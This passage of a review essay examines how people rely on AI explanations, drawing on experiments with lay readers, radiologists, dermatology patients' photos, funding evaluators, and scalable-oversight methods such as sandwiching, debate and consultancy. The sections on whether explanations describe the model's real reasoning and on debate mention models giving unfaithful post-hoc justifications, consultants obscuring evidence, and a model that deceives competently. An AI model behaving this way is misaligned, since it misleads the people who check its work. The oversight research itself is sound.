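Showing people only the passages worked better. They got 54% of claims right when ChatGPT was wrong, about the same as people who read both arguments, and kept more of the benefit when it was right. But they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 minute for people who read the single explanation. An organisation that replaces source documents with AI explanations may therefore save more than half of its reviewers' time but make them much less able to catch errors.

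Giving people both the passages and the explanation did not solve this. They took 2.7 minutes, so they evidently read the passages, but they were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong, 11 points lower than with the passages alone. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they added explanations to answers that already had links to sources. Si and colleagues had 16 people in each group, too few to measure the difference precisely, but the agreement between the two studies makes the difference more believable.

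### Length and stated confidence

A longer explanation can look more convincing even when the extra text does not help the reader check the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions, many at university or professional level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o. The questions were too hard for most people to answer unaided. After giving their estimates, participants on the multiple-choice questions chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

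In one experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Each response began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some responses contained only this statement, which was about nine words long. Others added a short explanation, typically of 24 to 34 words, or a long one, typically of 64 to 115 words.

Participants rated answers as more likely to be correct when they came with a short explanation than with none, and more likely still when the explanation was long. The evidence for both effects was strong. For the difference between short and long explanations, the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not. But the longer text did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that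 a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation, and the data favoured no difference between the two by about four to one.

Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, these values can be put on the scale used elsewhere, with

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

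where $\Phi$ converts a point on the standard normal curve into a proportion. An AUC of 0.54 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.14, and 0.57 to about 0.25. Both are very low, partly because the models' statements of confidence in this experiment had nothing to do with whether they were likely to be right.

This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, where three lines of reasoning produced no more agreement than one. But the two studies measured different things, and a probability on a continuous scale can show a rise in confidence that is too small to change a decision. The long explanations here were also three or four times as long as the short ones, so the difference was easier to notice.

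Statements of confidence had a strong effect. People gave higher probabilities to answers that the model was "somewhat sure" of than to answers it was "not sure" of, and the highest to answers it was "sure" of. This is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely an answer is to be right, and it could, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Steyvers and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the models and found that they separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was only about 0.59 to 0.60. In terms of $d'$, the models' own probabilities scored about 1 and the readers about 0.3. The ordinary explanations therefore did not convey most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt.

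To see what would happen if the wording matched the probabilities, the researchers reanalysed their existing responses, keeping only those where "not sure" came with a low probability, "somewhat sure" with a middling one and "sure" with a high one. For all three models, people told right answers from wrong ones better with these explanations than with ordinary ones. The gap between their average confidence and the models' accuracy also shrank. For example, someone who gives a probability of 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points.

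Here, one informative phrase at the start of the response helped. The simulation did not show matched wording to a new group of people, and participants rated probabilities instead of deciding whether to act on the advice. Even so, the result suggests an easy way to improve discrimination, provided that the system has usable probabilities and its wording matches them. Wording that does not match them can mislead people, as the uninformative statements of certainty did in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

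### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

An explanation can expose a wrong answer only if readers notice its flaws. How often they do seems to depend on the type of flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one example, which consisted of a picture, a short description of a situation, a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict.

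The researchers took sound reasoning generated by GPT-4V, a model that can process images. They left some of it unchanged and added one of three kinds of error to each of the other texts. An omission left out a step that the conclusion needed, a contradiction made the text conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system with similar judgements.

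| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| With a hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed contradictions and hallucinations about two thirds of the time, but most missed omissions. A careful reader can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice an omission, they have to know what should have been there, which comes close to working out the argument from scratch. Some people may also have noticed a gap but not counted it as an error because the missing step seemed too obvious to state.

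Participants who missed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 on average, nearly the same as people who saw sound reasoning. Those who spotted one averaged 3.30. Noticing a flaw may make people reject the verdict, but people who already disagree with a moral verdict could also be more likely to look for mistakes in the argument. Park and colleagues did not assign people to notice or miss errors, so the comparison cannot show whether the noticing or the disagreement came first.

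Omissions are also the flaw that reviewers are most likely to meet. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the errors in explanations from six current models, and by its classification omissions were more common than contradictions or hallucinations in all six. When asked to check reasoning, the same models caught only 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A prompt describing the types of error raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. Asking only about missing steps raised it to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound explanations. Nobody has yet tried equivalent instructions on the human participants.

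Park and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning to sound hesitant, neutral or confident. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hesitant versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone discourages scrutiny. However, the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%, so these lower percentages must also include sound explanations. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would mean that confident wording makes people less inclined to report errors in general, not necessarily worse at spotting them.

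The setting limits what we can conclude about reliance from these results. People often disagree about moral questions, and the researchers counted a verdict as correct if it matched the label in an existing dataset. They averaged their main results over correct and incorrect verdicts, so those results don't measure how often people accepted wrong advice. They also asked people directly whether there was an error, and readers who aren't asked would probably find fewer.

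The layout of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. GPT-5 produced the solutions, and the researchers used only problems it had solved correctly in every format. They then planted one error in some solutions and asked 50 people to say which step, if any, was wrong. Each person checked one problem in all six formats.

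| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Reported an error in a correct solution | Found the step with the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
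| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

Lim and colleagues argue that people prefer structured formats but check plain step-by-step reasoning better. The second half of this claim has more support than the first. People who checked plain reasoning found errors at the highest rate and raised the fewest false alarms. But the favourite format beat plain reasoning by only two votes among 50 people, 13 (26%) to 11 (22%). People were also partly right about what helped them. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and they found the planted error in it 90.5% of the time. However, they also reported more errors in correct solutions in this format than in any other, which in practice would mean rejecting more correct advice.

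The study is too small to rank the formats with confidence. Each percentage is based on at most 50 judgements, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates of false alarms is six or seven people at most. For the general-knowledge problems, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so the rates for finding errors do not all cover the same problems. The large differences in finding errors, such as 95.5% against 57.1%, are the most likely to recur in a bigger experiment. They suggest that headings and plans can make reasoning look organised without making a wrong step easier to see.

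### Whether the explanation describes how the model got its answer

An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, though readers may assume it does. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' step-by-step explanations could misrepresent what had determined their predictions. Palod and colleagues cite work, including the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showing that traces from newer reasoning models also may not match how the model arrived at its answer.

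People seem unable to judge from the text whether an explanation reflects the AI's actual reasoning. In the exam experiment, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the real traces. Text written to justify an answer is usually tidier than the working that produced the answer, and readers apparently took the tidier text as the better account of the process.

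Fok and Weld argue that a reviewer who only has to verify a particular answer may not need the explanation to be a true account of how the system reached it. But this does matter when the reviewer wants to learn about the system itself. Suppose an AI tool rejects a job applicant and cites a lack of management experience. A recruiter can confirm from the CV that the applicant has never managed anyone. But if the tool rejected the applicant because of a gap in employment, and would have given another reason for someone with management experience, the recruiter has learned nothing about why the tool rejects people. The recruiter could check a hundred such explanations, find each stated reason true of the applicant, and still not discover that the tool had turned down everyone with a career break.

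## Studies with doctors and expert evaluators

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public answering questions outside their field. Organisations usually ask people with relevant training to check an AI's output, and that training might make them harder to mislead. Studies of such people seem to conflict on which form of advice is best. AI advice that gave only a category, with no explanation, misled even very experienced radiologists, which suggests that AI should give reasons. Other radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. But when people screened proposals for a funding competition, written reasons made them more likely to follow the AI's advice without improving their decisions.

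### A category with no reasons

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on the BI-RADS scale. Categories 1 and 2 mean nothing looks suspicious, 3 means a finding is probably benign, and 4 and 5 mean it is suspicious enough for a biopsy. A difference of one category can determine whether a woman goes home, comes back early for another scan or has a biopsy.

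The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide which suggestions would be wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong category, so these figures give only an upper limit on over-reliance. Inexperienced readers accepted at most 80.2% of wrong suggestions, and very experienced readers at most 54.5%. At that limit, inexperienced readers would have accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, a $d'$ of roughly zero. Very experienced readers had a $d'$ of at least 0.8.

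The table compares reading with right AI suggestions to reading with wrong ones. It doesn't compare either with reading alone, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for diagnosis, treats simulated reading experiments as a reason for further research, not as proof of an effect in practice.

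The experiment shows that a bare answer can strongly influence professionals as well as the public. No group saw an explanation, so it didn't test whether explanations would have helped.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats of AI advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 real cases each from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list and had no time limit.

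One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The "standard output" gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, often just a restatement of the case. The "differential diagnosis" listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The third format explained step by step the reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
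|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Cases the model got right | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis listed) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points (p = 0.150) | +2.5 points (p = 0.446) | +12.2 points (p = 0.001) |
| Accepted when the model was right | 88.9% | 75.0% to 87.7% | 92.4% |
| Accepted when the model was wrong | 28.3% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 30.4% |

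Spitzer and colleagues report acceptance separately for sound and faulty explanations. The table shows a combined rate for the standard output and for the step-by-step reasoning, calculated from the reported percentages and group sizes. It shows the range for the differential diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The acceptance rates imply that the step-by-step group got at least 74% of cases right. Every group did worse than the model would have done alone, so this group's accuracy was below 80%. The same figures imply that radiologists without AI got between about 62% and 68% of cases right.

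Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when the model was right, so that they could follow good advice and override bad advice. This fits the finding that radiologists accepted far more wrong advice with the differential diagnosis, but not the comparison with the standard output. Radiologists accepted wrong advice about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 28% with the standard output. Their $d'$ was about 1.9 with the reasoning and 1.8 with the standard output, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

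The step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage in accuracy came entirely from cases where the model was right. Correct diagnoses that matched the model's made up 73.9% of all answers in that group and 66.7% in the standard group. About 4.5 points of the difference arose because the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. The other 2.7 points arose because radiologists in the step-by-step group accepted right answers slightly more often. Much of the benefit therefore came from one more correct answer by the model rather than from a better way of presenting the same advice.

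Spitzer and colleagues tried to control for this difference in the model's accuracy in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard output (p = 0.016). Second, they looked only at cases where the diagnoses and explanations were equally sound in every group, which left eight of the 20, judging by the percentages. In these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the standard output, and the effect of the reasoning was not significant. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference, but the groups also received different advice in those cases.

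In the step-by-step group, half of the model's correct diagnoses came with a faulty explanation. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of these, compared with 90.8% of the correct diagnoses that came with a sound explanation. If they had been checking the reasoning, they should have been more doubtful when it contained mistakes. They were probably comparing the diagnosis with their own reading of the scan and paying less attention to the explanation. This helped them here because the diagnoses were correct.

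Radiologists who were given a differential diagnosis listing five possibilities still gave the first one as their answer at least 63% of the time when it was wrong. This was the most surprising result, because medical training encourages doctors to consider alternatives so that they do not settle on one diagnosis too soon, and a list of five should help them do this. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. That would explain why radiologists failed to think of diagnoses missing from the list, but not why they preferred the first one. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list.

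Unlike the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, the list gave no argument against the first diagnosis. It gave only a reason for each one, so it may have looked like a ranking to follow. The model also made errors on different cases in each format, and the extra wrong answers in the list may have been unusually plausible.

### Skin conditions, with doctors and lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested doctors and members of the public on different tasks but with the same four formats. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Participants saw the AI's prediction and stated confidence alone, with a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced the prediction, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with an explanation written by GPT-4V.

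The 623 participants without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. Participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with the AI.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
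|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations produced the biggest gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the biggest loss when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues found that this extra loss was statistically significant (p = 0.035). The task had only two possible answers, so the break-even formula applies directly. Written explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than $6.5/(4.8+6.5) \approx 58\%$ of the time. With this AI, they improved it by about three points.

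GPT-4V wrote explanations to fit the AI's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. When the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the reader could see that the mole was uneven. But someone without training doesn't know how uneven a mole has to be before it is worrying, so checking for asymmetry gives them false confidence in the prediction.

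The 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph, with no patient history and no list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that this difference was not statistically significant, although news reports emphasised that doctors did best without explanations. The 95% interval for the effect of adding written explanations runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

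Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a doctor whose first diagnosis was wrong could switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis without any change in accuracy. The doctors' first answers were wrong nearly nine times out of ten, so their accuracy could not fall much. To show that the doctors resisted, the researchers would need to report how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer and colleagues did for radiologists.

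Written explanations may also have helped doctors recognize which of their diagnoses were doubtful. Confidence matched accuracy more closely among doctors who saw explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than among doctors working without AI (0.08), a significant difference (p = 0.018). The experiment did not let doctors consult specialists, but in practice a doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can ask a specialist about those patients.

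### Proposals with no known right answer

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested written reasons in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each of 48 funding proposals for improving fairness in health was good enough to go on to the next round. They made 3,002 decisions in total.

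GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Evaluators worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. Some criteria were objective, meaning evaluators could settle them from facts in the application, and others were a matter of opinion.

The paper's emphasis has changed across its several versions. The main findings of the 2024 version were about compliance. Evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, narratives raised compliance by 12 points over the recommendation alone. Narratives made no clear difference when the grounds were objective.

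The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, also reports that both forms of AI advice led to better screening decisions than no AI, but that narratives brought no improvement over the recommendation alone. In the latest version, as Wright (2026) describes it in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not. All the versions report the same experiment, so the later ones do not independently confirm the first.

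Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded, so the researchers compared evaluators' decisions with those of a separate panel of experts. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version by the consultancy Okoone. A decision counted as a false negative if the evaluator failed a proposal that the panel would have advanced, and as a false positive if the evaluator passed one that the panel would have stopped.

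Agreement with experts is a reasonable standard for first-round screening, since the organisers want screeners to choose what their experts would choose, but it doesn't measure whether the projects eventually succeed. If the panel was too cautious about unusual ideas, an evaluator who backed a good one would score lower. And if GPT-4's recommendations tend to match the panel's preferences, following them will look like better judgement even when both are wrong.

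Narratives mainly made evaluators more willing to fail proposals when GPT-4 recommended it. According to Okoone, this reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives. A score that counts both errors equally may not reflect the harm from such a shift. Suppose narratives lead evaluators to fail ten more proposals that the panel would have failed and ten more that it would have advanced. Agreement with the panel stays the same, but the competition loses ten promising projects and saves only the time it would have spent on ten weak ones in the next round.

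Most of the influence came from the recommendation itself. According to Okoone, evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's about 75% of the time, whether or not its recommendations came with a narrative. Evaluators who never saw the recommendations matched them 54% of the time. By Berger and colleagues' approach, evaluators therefore switched to GPT-4's view in nearly half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed (21 of 46 percentage points). Since narratives made little difference to the overall rate, any extra compliance they caused must have been small or limited to certain decisions, such as failing a proposal on subjective grounds.

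The researchers also tracked evaluators' mouse clicks. In the 2024 version, when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a narrative. The latest version argues that narratives discourage useful overrides because people read them instead of checking for themselves. Both could be true if a few careful readers check the narrative's claims while everyone else just reads them. But people who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to overrule it.

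### Why the conclusions differ

None of these studies provides good evidence that written reasons helped people catch more of the AI's errors. Their results differ much more on whether reasons improved final decisions, which depends on the tasks as well as the reasons.

One difference between the studies is how good the AI's judgments were compared with those of the people it advised. GPT-4, when it reasoned step by step, did better than radiologists working alone, and the skin-lesion AI did better than lay people, so extra agreement was likely to raise accuracy in both studies. In the funding competition, the extra agreement was concentrated on recommendations to fail a proposal, so it reduced one kind of error but increased another.

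The studies also differed in what readers could check.

| Task | What the reader could check the advice against | Standard for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | The image, with no reasons to test | A reference category |
| Diagnosing radiology cases | The scans and a short case description | The published diagnosis |
| Judging skin lesions | The photograph, which lay people had little knowledge to interpret | The known diagnosis |
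| Screening proposals | The application for objective criteria, but only personal judgement for subjective ones | The view of an expert panel |

The results for proposals fit the verifiability account well. Narratives had little effect where evaluators could look up the relevant fact, and more where the criterion was a matter of opinion. An evaluator can check whether an applicant has tested a product with patients, but no fact in the application can refute the claim that an idea is not very original.

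The radiology results fit less neatly. The radiologists had the scans and the training to interpret them, yet faulty reasoning didn't make them more doubtful of correct diagnoses. Evidently, people who can check an explanation don't always do so. The radiologists' own knowledge probably protected them more than checking the explanations did, since they rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses even with the standard output, which gave them almost no reasons to examine.

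Time pressure may also matter. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, whereas the evaluators were sifting rapidly, which Lane and Boussioux associate with high cognitive load in their 2025 working paper. Under the cost-of-checking account, people who are short of time have more to gain from accepting a ready-made reason. However, neither study varied the time available, and the tasks differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of time pressure.

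### How much expertise protects people

The mammography experiment gives the clearest evidence that experience helps doctors resist wrong AI suggestions. Very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, although the two groups were almost equally accurate when it was right. But even the very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones.

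Xu and colleagues compared the primary care doctors with 320 medical students on the same task. They labelled participants "deferential" if they gave no correct answers on the cases where the AI was wrong, and found more such participants among the students (p = 0.037). But participants could also get this label because they lacked knowledge. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would get two cases wrong about $0.885^2 = 78\%$ of the time, and so would usually be labelled deferential. Students who know less dermatology would get the label more often even if they trusted the AI no more than the doctors did.

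The same problem affects the finding that the least able participants were the most deferential. Lay people labelled deferential had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. People with less knowledge would do worse on the cases the AI got wrong even if they never deferred, though they plausibly also defer more, since they have less reason to trust their own answers.

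In the funding competition, narratives influenced experts and other evaluators about equally. This does not necessarily conflict with the mammography result, because the two studies defined "expert" differently. Lane and colleagues counted 72 evaluators as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community volunteers. The experts knew the competition, but they did not necessarily know more about the health problems the proposals addressed. It is also unclear what knowledge would help an expert spot a poor argument about subjective criteria.

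Xu, the skin study's lead author, thinks knowledge of the subject might matter because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's answer with it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The radiologists' indifference to faulty reasoning fits this account. Xu's account also implies that experts lose much of their protection when a case is unfamiliar and they have no diagnosis of their own.

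Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its classifications. These ratings of trust and confidence do not measure how much the dermatologists relied on the AI.

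Experts also reject correct advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not compare formats, and physicians may have both ignored good answers and asked the model poor questions. In the radiology experiment, everyone with AI received the model's diagnosis automatically, but radiologists who saw the standard output still rejected 11% of its correct answers, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected 8%.

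## Experiments in which people check models that know more than they do

The radiologists who rejected most of the wrong diagnoses could read the scans themselves, but people who supervise a model that knows more than they do have much less to check its answers against. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Researchers in the field look for methods that will keep working as models become more capable than their supervisors.

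The form of advice matters more when the model knows more than the people supervising it, because they have to decide mainly from what it displays. A verdict with a fluent argument for it gives them little basis for rejecting it. Researchers have therefore tried other displays, such as arguments from opposing sides or source quotations with no verdict.

### A hopeful early result

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried out sandwiching, an experimental method proposed by Cotra in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. Bowman and colleagues simplified the method by using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place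 of the experts.

Participants answered 100 four-option questions while chatting freely with a language model, and another 100 alone. One group had exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school, university and professional subjects. The other had questions about stories of about 5,000 words and a five-minute limit, too short to read the story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
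| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People with the model clearly outperformed both people alone and the model alone. But each score for people is an average of only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth participant from each group, who had done far better alone than the others. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a supervisor in the situation the experiment was meant to imitate.

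Some participants decided on their own to ask the model for facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole. One wrote that this avoided getting "primed into believing false answers".

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and drew a less hopeful conclusion. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it led Recchia and colleagues to suggest that some of the gain could be explained by participants simply answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

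A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose people know a share $k$ of the exam answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone is then $k + (1-k)/4 = 0.572$, which gives $k \approx 0.43$. If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions too, their accuracy becomes

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76.$$

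The participants scored 75.4%. The calculation favors the strategy because it assumes that people know exactly which answers they know. But it shows that a person and a model can reach this score together even if the person catches no errors on questions they couldn't already answer. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, somewhat below the participants' 76.8%. Participants had the text of the stories in front of them, and some asked the model for a quotation and looked it up.

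### Two interventions against confirmation bias

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. They suspected that people who expect a model to be right will look for signs that it is, and they tested two ways to counter this.

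In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one from each subject. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants made a first guess, questioned the model in a chat, and answered again. Before the chat, half of them read two arguments from a language model, one for each option. Everyone received guidelines based on strategies that had seemed to help Bowman's participants, including asking for facts first.

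Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time, so checking it made their results slightly worse on average (p = 0.007). Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase the improvement from first answer to last.

People who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned the second comparison. Si and colleagues found that arguments for both sides made people less accurate when the model was right, but Recchia and colleagues did not.

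Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, so there were 192 chances to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had simply switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. Participants therefore caught roughly one error in five by questioning the model. They might catch fewer with a better model, since Recchia and colleagues point out that a model with consistent but mistaken beliefs, or one that deceives competently, would not contradict itself.

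In the second experiment, people had more time and could consult outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on much the same subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its argument. Half also saw a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check the answer. For a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry", for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that differed between the options.

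The freelancers with the list got 73% right and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). Neither group beat the 75% that someone could get without doing any research. The list evidently wasn't enough, even though subject experts had judged that when the model was wrong, at least one question on it was likely to steer a reader towards the right answer. Often fewer than half of the questions were likely to do so.

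Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias would explain this, but so would sources that were misleading or too hard for a layperson to interpret. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the freelancers with people who did the same research without seeing the model's answer, but Recchia and colleagues recruited only ten such people.

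### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a method for supervising capable models. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable person judges between them. The hope is that a false claim will be easier to attack than to defend. A single-turn debate is much like two arguments shown side by side, but in longer debates each side can also answer the other.

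Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer. They make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were less accurate under this kind of consultancy than under debate. Many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate.

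*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what human judges believed before they heard any arguments. The questions were about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

This is modest evidence for debate. The judges in the debate group started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. The final gap between the groups was only about nine points. The smallest numbers of judgements that fit these percentages are 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy. If the samples were that small, chance could easily produce a nine-point gap.

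A consultant who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline. In ordinary use a model argues for its own answer, an arrangement called *open consultancy*, and a good model's answer is right far more often than not. The freelancers had open consultancy, and the people who chatted with GPT-3.5 had an interactive version of it. Neither intervention clearly beat open consultancy on overall accuracy.

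### Quotations without a verdict

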